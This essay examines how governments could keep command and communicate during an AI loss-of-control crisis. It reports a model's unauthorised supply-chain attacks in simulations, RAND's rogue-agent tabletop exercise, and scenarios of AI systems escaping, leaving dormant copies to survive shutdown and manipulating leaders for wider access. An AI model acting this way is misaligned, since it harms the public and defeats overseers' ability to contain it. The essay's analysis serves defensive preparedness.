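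Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one of the network's protections was off for technical reasons. The software lacked the most recent security updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network had none of the old equipment and careless users that often give intruders an easy way into a real organisation. The test also left out cloud services, which most organisations rely on. The results therefore don't give the probability that a model could break into a ministry.

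The largest omission was a team of defenders. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an alarm. Ordinary defenders might not have made much difference, though. If they had a 1% chance each day of noticing an intruder, they would catch a 15-hour intrusion before it finished less than 1% of the time. They would need a daily chance of about 66% to have an even chance of catching it.

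The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

AISI told the models to attack, so its test measures ability and provides little evidence of whether a model would attack unasked. Simulations provide some evidence on that question. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In the real world, people are still behind the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a marked increase since September in attacks that use AI, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Nobody has shown that a system could break out, survive attempts to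 shut it down and then hunt a government's leaders.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND began simulating an attack of this kind with people who might have to deal with a real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise over two months. Each run had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. All 11 players in the last run were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third run was.

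In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

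The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Partner, if possible |
| An AI system outside human control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

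The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Suppose the evidence made China 60% likely to be responsible, with terrorists and an AI system at 20% each. If advisers treated China as the attacker, there would be a 40% chance that they were confronting an innocent country whose help they needed. An AI system might also plant evidence against China to provoke that confrontation and prevent the two countries from cooperating. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might be using.

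In every run the players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated the machines. All four groups also wanted a way to strike back at the AI agents, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn.

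Every group recommended actions that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and the public. But players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have got into much of the world's telecommunications, so the usual ways of reaching companies, allies and the public would be unreliable. Those players concluded that the government would need secure and trusted channels.

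An exercise like this is useful for showing which questions people would have to answer. Attribution dominated all four runs, even though the players were different. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or which response would work, because the researchers wrote the attacker's behaviour in advance and deliberately emphasised loss of control. Many players also had a prior interest in AI, so other officials might have reacted differently.

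The exercise also gave the players things that a real attack might take away. They were all alive and in contact, they had an expert briefing they could trust, and in the second turn the organisers told them who the attacker was. This may be why three of the four groups did not raise the problem of trusted communications. To test command capacity, the organisers would have had to remove some players without warning, cut others off, and include a false report in the briefing.

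### Who would decide?

The players also wanted a detailed plan made before the crisis. Three recent frameworks offer parts of one. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on detecting a problem and passing on the warning. Stix and colleagues focus on limiting what AI systems can do, before anything goes wrong, and Gruetzemacher focuses on containing a system that has already escaped control.

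| Framework | Who decides | How they communicate | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | AI developers, using escalation procedures they have practised, together with governments | Incident reports, protected channels for whistleblowers, and links between companies and countries | The ability to contain the system before it controls too many resources |
| Stix and colleagues | Whoever deploys the system, in advance | Monitoring by people and AI, and emergency plans that are easy to start | Limits on what the system can reach and do |
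| Gruetzemacher | Automatic switches for accidents, and increasingly senior officials for a hostile system | International coordination, with default actions if contact fails | Government, and supplies of food, medicine and power |

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A continuity plan needs one too. If a laboratory calls a ministry at night to report a model behaving strangely, the duty officer has to know whether to log the call or alert the cabinet immediately.

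Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Continuity of government matters mainly in a bounded loss of control, because the government keeps working during a deviation and would have nobody to govern after extinction.

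Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they would do. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre, Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock exchange falls. A hostile system would call for deliberate steps, each approved at a higher level than the last. Class 2 would need approval from the highest political authority, because cutting off power could endanger billions of people who depend on it for medical care, food and water.

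That makes a living, reachable leader essential to the most drastic defence. As a fallback, Gruetzemacher proposes that standing protocols might have to order the shutdown by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This is a form of pre-delegation and, like any rule that treats silence as evidence, it is open to manipulation. An enemy state could trigger a national blackout just by jamming the right channels.

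How much evidence is needed to justify a shutdown depends on a guess about how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose a shutdown would have a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe and would do a tenth as much harm. It would be worth ordering only if the catastrophe was at least 20% likely. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the shutdown, 0.2% would be enough. An official who took human extinction seriously might therefore black out a country on very weak evidence, while one who thought extinction far-fetched might wait too long.

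### Shutting down the networks a government needs

Shutting down networks to contain an AI system would also cut off the government's own communications. The public telephone networks and the internet, FEMA's example of an agency's primary channel, would be among the first to be shut down. An alternate site would lose its connections too.

Officials would still have to tell operators, most of them private companies, what to disconnect, and then check that they had done it. Suppose the government had to reach 500 operators by radio, taking five minutes with each to prove its identity, give the order and hear it repeated. One station would need about 42 hours, and ten stations would need about four. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's test was 15.4 hours.

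Restarting networks after a shutdown would be harder than shutting them down. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, ready to start again when restrictions eased. If there were 1,000 copies, each on its own device, and the shutdown had an independent 99.9% chance of reaching each device, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one copy stayed online. A shutdown can still be worthwhile if some copies survive, because it stops them from spreading or acting together. But somebody has to search for the remaining copies and decide which networks are safe to reconnect, perhaps over weeks, and every restart order must be authenticated.

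A government could ease the conflict by keeping channels that can carry orders but are too slow to carry an AI system. Suppose a system's files fill one terabyte. A fibre-optic link running at 10 billion bits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes, while a high-frequency radio link at 10,000 bits per second would take 25 years. The government could leave the radio link running during a shutdown with little risk that the system would copy itself across it.

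A slow radio link could still carry a short command to a copy of the AI system already waiting at the other end, or a forged order to a person. Operators would have to keep the radios disconnected from computers, read messages aloud or type them by hand, and check them with paper codes or one-time tags. Cold War planners would have found most of this familiar. A few thousand trained people with radios can pass on orders this way, but they cannot run a tax system, a hospital network or a modern supply chain.

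Officials can also prepare in advance to make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicine and power. Leaders who know that people will still have food are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one, and an AI system would have more reason to expect them to do so. The same preparations would help after a solar storm or an ordinary war, so the case for them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

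### Does human command make catastrophe less likely?

The case for continuity of government as a defence against AI catastrophe rests on five premises:

1. Some actions could stop or limit an attack by an AI system outside human control.
2. At least some of them require orders from a lawful authority that people believe and obey.
3. Such an attack might destroy the government's ability to give those orders.
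4. Continuity measures would make that ability more likely to survive.
5. Surviving leaders would usually choose well enough to do more good than harm.

There is least agreement about whether the system could be shut down. An operator can switch off a data centre, but many of RAND's players doubted that anything would work once the agents had spread. Much depends on how early people notice the escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a system escapes but before it sets up copies elsewhere, when a fast response has a much better chance of working.

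The second premise is true of the most drastic measures. No company could lawfully black out a country or ask China to join a coordinated shutdown. The premise is weaker for small incidents, because a developer can stop its own model without asking anybody and an automatic circuit breaker needs no order. Fast command matters less in a country that has more safeguards of this kind.

Israel isolated Iran's leaders with human operators who used AI to search data. An AI system outside human control might not target leaders, but it could plausibly have a similar effect on command if it spread through telephone and computer networks for other reasons.

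Current American plans support the fourth premise only modestly, because they deal better with lost communication channels than with an intruder. Separate radios, paper lists and one-time keys would support it much better, because they share little with the networks an AI system would use.

The fifth premise is partly about judgement. Leaders might blame the wrong country or black out their own country unnecessarily. They could also use the emergency to seize power, especially if AI systems carried out their orders. Continuity measures preserve a country's leadership whether it is good or bad.

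Even if all five premises are true to some degree, their combined effect is modest. Suppose that effective actions exist in 30% of such attacks, that half of those actions need a government's order, that better continuity measures raise the chance of command surviving by 30 percentage points, and that surviving leaders choose correctly 60% of the time. The measures would then prevent a catastrophe in 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 2.7%, of attacks. That is well worth the price of radios and paper codes, provided that the measures don't make abuse much easier, but it would be a poor reason to worry less about preventing loss of control.

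### If the AI system is far more capable than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the first premise for the most capable systems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people could not defeat a superintelligence, an AI system much better than humans at almost every mental task. They say nobody can predict how it would win, just as a beginner who is certain to lose to a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves. If they are right, the 30% in the calculation should be close to zero. At 3%, continuity measures would prevent a catastrophe in only about one attack in 370.

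Building on work by researchers at RAND, Gruetzemacher replies that physical and mathematical limits apply even to a superintelligence, so it could forge a one-time tag only by a lucky guess. Engineers could build other essential systems around such limits. For example, a robot's hardware could shut it down unless it regularly received a code from equipment that people controlled. Power stations could have a physical off switch that no software could override, and restarting a station could require two people on site.

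These measures would force the attacker to use methods that might fail or give it away, such as deceiving people, though they would not make victory certain. If a plan had five such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would go unnoticed about a third of the time.

The limits are real, but they protect only systems designed around them, and hardly any government works that way today. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would first have to list everything that could make recovery impossible, and an attacker needs to find only one thing they missed. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because chess gives both sides equal pieces and a superintelligence might begin with very little. The comparison is strongest if people have already handed control of factories, weapons and power stations to AI.

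Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, these preparations could still help, because a less capable system might escape first. GPT-6 Astra can break into a hardened network but solved none of Irregular's hardest problems. Human command would matter most against a system more capable than that but short of superintelligence.

### If there is no attack

Humans might also lose control gradually, over years in which nothing looks like an emergency. Gruetzemacher calls this slow capture. Ministries come to depend on AI for more of their work, staff lose the skills to do it themselves, and supervision becomes a formality. An order of succession does not help if every office still has a lawful holder who approves whatever the software recommends. If a department that can do all its essential work without AI lost 10% of its remaining ability each year, it could do less than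 half of that work on its own after seven years.

Continuity plans depend on a trigger, so they are poorly suited to this problem, but agencies could adapt their exercises to measure it. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for two days each year and record which essential tasks its staff could still complete. Under Stix and colleagues' approach, agencies would act earlier, checking whether a system needs each power before granting it. The weakness of both remedies is that a ministry could fail the test, or grant the power anyway, because doing the work without AI had become too expensive.

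An AI system might also persuade leaders instead of killing them. A president who trusted an AI adviser might remove safeguards, reject warnings or order an attack on another country. The order would be lawful and genuine, and the president would be alive and well. Succession rules would even protect the president's position against officials who saw what was happening. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might similarly manipulate poorly informed users into giving them wider access.

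Dual control would help somewhat, but it would add little if both officials read briefings written by the same system, so at least one should get information from people and paper records. Leaders could also agree in advance that, unless they are responding to an immediate attack, they will wait a day before making any irreversible decision and discuss it in a room without AI. An attacker that had to persuade several people who checked each other's facts would be much more likely to fail and be discovered.

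## How could people coordinate if the national government stayed silent?

A government that shut down telephone networks and the internet to contain an AI system would also leave its towns and regions on their own, perhaps for days. An attacker could cut the same networks without warning. Towns and regions would still have to share fuel, keep roads open and look for people in trouble. How well they managed would depend largely on what they had agreed beforehand.

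### Choosing the same place without talking

People can sometimes coordinate without an agreement. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go if they had to meet somebody in New York and neither could contact the other. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. It stands out to each person, partly because each expects it to stand out to the others.

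Focal points depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents in New Haven tended to choose Grand Central as a meeting place in New York, where their trains arrive, but people from elsewhere might have chosen Times Square. Focal points also become less reliable as groups grow. When Schelling asked people to match a partner by picking heads or tails, 36 of 42 picked heads. At that rate, two people chosen at random would match about 75% of the time, but ten would all pick heads only about 21% of the time.

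Sometimes people need to make different choices. Suppose five towns each have one rescue team, and five villages need help. If every team goes to the most obvious village, the other four get no help. If each team picks a village at random, between one and two villages are still missed on average. A written list that assigns each town a different village solves the problem.

Israel stole Iran's list of refuges from a database. An attacker can't steal a focal point that way, but can guess it as easily as a friend can. Focal points therefore suit towns that want their neighbours to find them much better than they suit a president's successor in hiding.

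### Orders that explain their purpose

In mission command, a commander explains what the force must achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The Prussian army developed it in the nineteenth century, and NATO armies teach it today. A soldier whose only order is to hold a bridge may stay there after the enemy has crossed somewhere else. A soldier who knows that the purpose is to keep the enemy out of a town will see the need to move.

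Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Horatio Nelson explained his plan to his captains and told them that a captain who could not see his signals would do well enough by bringing his ship alongside an enemy's. A French marksman shot Nelson early in the fighting, but his fleet went on to capture or destroy 18 of the 33 enemy ships without losing any of its own. The British crews were also much better trained than their opponents, so the plan was not the only reason they won.

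### Five towns without a capital

Suppose power, telephones and the internet fail one morning across a valley with five towns. Weston has the only hospital, and Norbury has the only fuel depot. Nobody hears anything from the capital. The year before, the five councils agreed a short plan, and each keeps a copy on paper:

1. The purpose is to keep the hospital and water supply running and the roads open until a higher authority takes over.
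2. Each town checks the villages assigned to it.
3. Radio operators listen on an agreed frequency for the first five minutes of every hour.
4. One person from each town goes to the bridge at noon every day, or to the crossroads school if the bridge is unsafe.
5. No town may close a road to its neighbours or take their supplies. An outside order to do so counts only if somebody brings it in person or it carries a valid paper code.
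6. Emergency powers lapse after three days unless the town's council renews them.

Norbury's standing instructions are to send fuel to the hospital by the river road, but abandoned lorries are blocking it. The driver takes the hill road instead, because he knows what the fuel is for. If he knew only the route, he might turn back and wait for new orders.

The fixed listening times matter because the towns have to save their batteries. If two towns each chose five minutes of the hour at random, their listening periods would overlap only 17% of the time. For much of the twentieth century, ships' radio operators solved a similar problem by stopping transmissions for three minutes twice an hour to listen for faint distress calls.

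On the second day, somebody on the radio claims to speak for the interior ministry and orders the towns to close their roads. Nobody can authenticate the order, so the towns keep the roads open. They lose perhaps a day if the order was genuine, but avoid cutting off their own hospital if it was forged. They might sensibly make an exception for orders to take shelter, because obeying a false one usually does less harm than ignoring a real one.

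### Emergency broadcasts

The United States can reach most of its people by radio if the internet fails. The Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025) describes 77 stations that FEMA connects to its operations centres by secure telephone line. These stations have generators and backup communications equipment, and directly reach over 90% of the population. Other stations pick up the message and rebroadcast it, and more stations relay it from them. The president is supposed to be able to address the country this way within ten minutes, although no president has used the system outside a test.

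FEMA can also send alerts to stations and mobile phones over the internet. Recent national tests used the two routes differently:

| Test | How the alert started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Radio relay only | 89.3% of participating broadcasters and other services received it |
| October 2023 | Internet gateway, with the radio relay behind it | 96.6% received it |
| November 2026 | Internet gateway | Initial reports of no major technical problems |

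The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, attributed much of the 2023 improvement to the internet route, according to *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024). The 2021 figure is therefore the better guide to a network shutdown, when more than one participant in ten might receive no alert.

The latest test also started through FEMA's internet gateway, as McLane (2026) explained beforehand in *FEMA Outlines Expectations for National EAS Test*, so it is weak evidence about the radio relay. Langan (2026) reported encouraging first results in *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*. The alert went only to television and radio, and *Didn't Get Tuesday’s FEMA Emergency Alert Test?* (Griffiths, 2026) questions whether that can reach people who mostly use streaming and digital news.

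Broadcasts can also be forged. *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (Coats, 2026) reports that the FCC adopted its first mandatory security standards for the alert system after intruders hijacked several radio stations in 2025 and 2026. The commission also wants stations to accept internet alerts only if they have a valid digital signature. This should cause few problems, since only 23 of 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported trouble with the signature, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026).

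Adding signatures to the radio relay is harder, because stations send the data as slow audio tones. An FCC advisory group calculated that a typical signature would add 8.6 seconds, and each station in the chain might add that delay again. Four relays would then delay an alert by about 34 seconds. Stations would also need the internet to get current keys, so a long shutdown could leave them unable to verify a real alert. A one-time tag would be much shorter, but thousands of stations would have to guard the same secret key.

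The FCC (2026) decided in a draft order to keep the old relay because removing it would leave a gap when other routes fail. That seems right, though it means accepting some risk of forgery to keep a system that works without the internet.

Some listeners may distrust even a genuine message. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 study in which strong party supporters were more likely to believe an alert from a leader of their own party. An acting president whom few people recognised could have trouble persuading the other party's supporters to take shelter.

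### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The state's emergency agency had been running a drill, and the employee on duty thought it was real.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The employee sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells Governor David Ige that it is false |
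| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | Ige shares the correction, after a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system |

The times after the first come from MPR News (2018). The official correction came 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a real one would have landed long before the correction.

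The alert technology worked as intended. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on the FCC's behalf that most broadcasters and all four national mobile carriers in Hawaii had passed on the alert within seconds. They had no discretion to question it under either alert system. The failures were in the agency's procedures. The recording that started the drill contained both the word "exercise" and the text of a real alert, the supervisor was out of the room, one person could send the alert alone, and the checklist had no step for correcting a mistake.

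The military's Pacific Command quickly confirmed that there was no missile, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But this was of little use to people who had no way to hear it. Many called the emergency number, but NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* notes that congestion blocked many of the calls.

Hawaii now requires two people to log in separately and approve a missile alert. The FCC recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the original alert, which helps when an alert was sent by mistake. But an attacker who had sent a false alert might also block the correction, so people would need another source to check, such as a local station whose staff they knew.

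### Amateur radio and regional centres

Broadcasting works in one direction, so a town that needs insulin must have another way to ask for it. Amateur radio is one of the few civilian systems that would allow this. The United States has more than 700,000 licensed amateurs, many with equipment that can run on a car battery. Handheld radios cover a town, while high-frequency radios can reach other states without relying on a network. When Hurricane Maria knocked out about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites in 2017, the American Red Cross sent more than 20 volunteer operators with radios, who passed on information about survivors.

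American rules forbid amateur radio operators from disguising the meaning of their messages, so an enemy can listen to everything. Anyone can also use somebody else's call sign. Amateur radio is therefore better for requests and reports than for secret orders, unless both operators have paper codes that prove who is speaking.

Requests also need to reach somebody who can act on them. Every American state has an emergency operations centre and a governor who commands the state's National Guard unless the president takes control of it. The states have agreed to lend one another staff and equipment, and the agreement settles in advance who pays and who is legally responsible. They sent about 66,000 people to the Gulf Coast under this agreement after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. But a governor has to ask for help first, so the agreement depends on state capitals being able to communicate with one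 another.

In 1939, Britain appointed regional commissioners who could take over the powers of government in any region that lost contact with London, though none ever had to. Such a commissioner could settle disputes between towns, but would also hold enormous power with nobody above them.

### When local initiative helped and when it harmed

After Hurricane Katrina, the Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, partly because local commanders could move aircraft and boats without asking headquarters. Crews from different bases had the same training and could work together immediately.

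New Orleans police also acted with little supervision. On 4 September 2005, officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two, and then lied about it. A few days earlier, police in the neighbouring town of Gretna had blocked a bridge that New Orleans officials were telling people to use to escape. Rumours of widespread violence, many of them false, had made both police forces more fearful.

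Local initiative is safest when people agree on the goal, can see the results and can reverse their mistakes. Rescue crews could see who needed help, and a mistake usually meant a wasted trip. The police were armed and had bad information, with nobody to check it. All three conditions held in New York on 11 September 2001, when ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Lower Manhattan. Many of the boats had started before the Coast Guard broadcast a call for help. People are more likely to remember successes like this, which probably makes improvisation look more reliable than it is.

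In spring 2020, American states bid against one another for the same ventilators and masks. Each governor was acting sensibly for one state, but the bidding raised prices and sent supplies to whoever paid most. A national buyer or a prior agreement between the states could have sent the equipment where patients needed it.

Independent units can also keep fighting too long. The Confederate warship Shenandoah captured more than 20 American whaling ships in the Arctic in June 1865, over two months after the main Confederate army surrendered. Its captain had seen a newspaper report of the surrender, but the same paper reported the Confederate president's promise to fight on. He stopped in August, when the crew of a British ship confirmed that the war was over. Iran's isolated missile units raised the same problem in 2026. If a signal can suspend a standing order to fight, the enemy needs to know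 what that signal is.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

Ending a fight may also require rival governments to communicate with each other. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the end of the crisis, the Soviet government was broadcasting its replies on public radio to save time.

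The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used teleprinters, never a red telephone. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. The planners preferred text because it left a record, gave translators exact wording to work from, and gave leaders time to consult before answering. On the telephone, a tired or angry leader might have said something that an interpreter then made worse. Text also needs very little transmission capacity.

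The two governments encrypted their messages with one-time keys on paper tape, which each delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. The keys kept the messages secret but did not by themselves prove that nobody had altered the text. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a dead line quickly. A Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each cut the cable. In 1971, the governments agreed to add satellite links.

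Leaders first used the link in a crisis in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Johnson used it to prevent a misunderstanding, telling Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to help the ship. The link could not remove the real conflict, however, and two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

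### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, something the players in RAND's simulated attack had wanted. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. China's State Council used almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a separate dialogue on risks and benefits was due to meet by November.

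Neither announcement specifies who would answer, what counts as an incident, whether the channel carries text or voice, or which networks it uses. Without those details, we can't tell whether the channel would work if commercial networks were corrupted. A channel that relied on ordinary telephones or email would probably fail or give attackers another way to send forged messages. One with its own circuits, a radio backup and keys exchanged in person could keep working, and the technology for that has existed since 1963. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient communications system for crises between states.

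Communication between governments also depends on someone answering the call. After an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could give officials even less time to decide whether to talk, and the official on duty might know very little about what was happening. Chatham House, a British research institute, points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. It recommends emergency links between companies and governments, and draft agreements that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis.

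Washington and Beijing could resolve some of the doubt about the channel without publishing technical details. They could test it every day (the Americans and Soviets tested theirs every hour) and occasionally try it with commercial telephones and the internet switched off at both ends.
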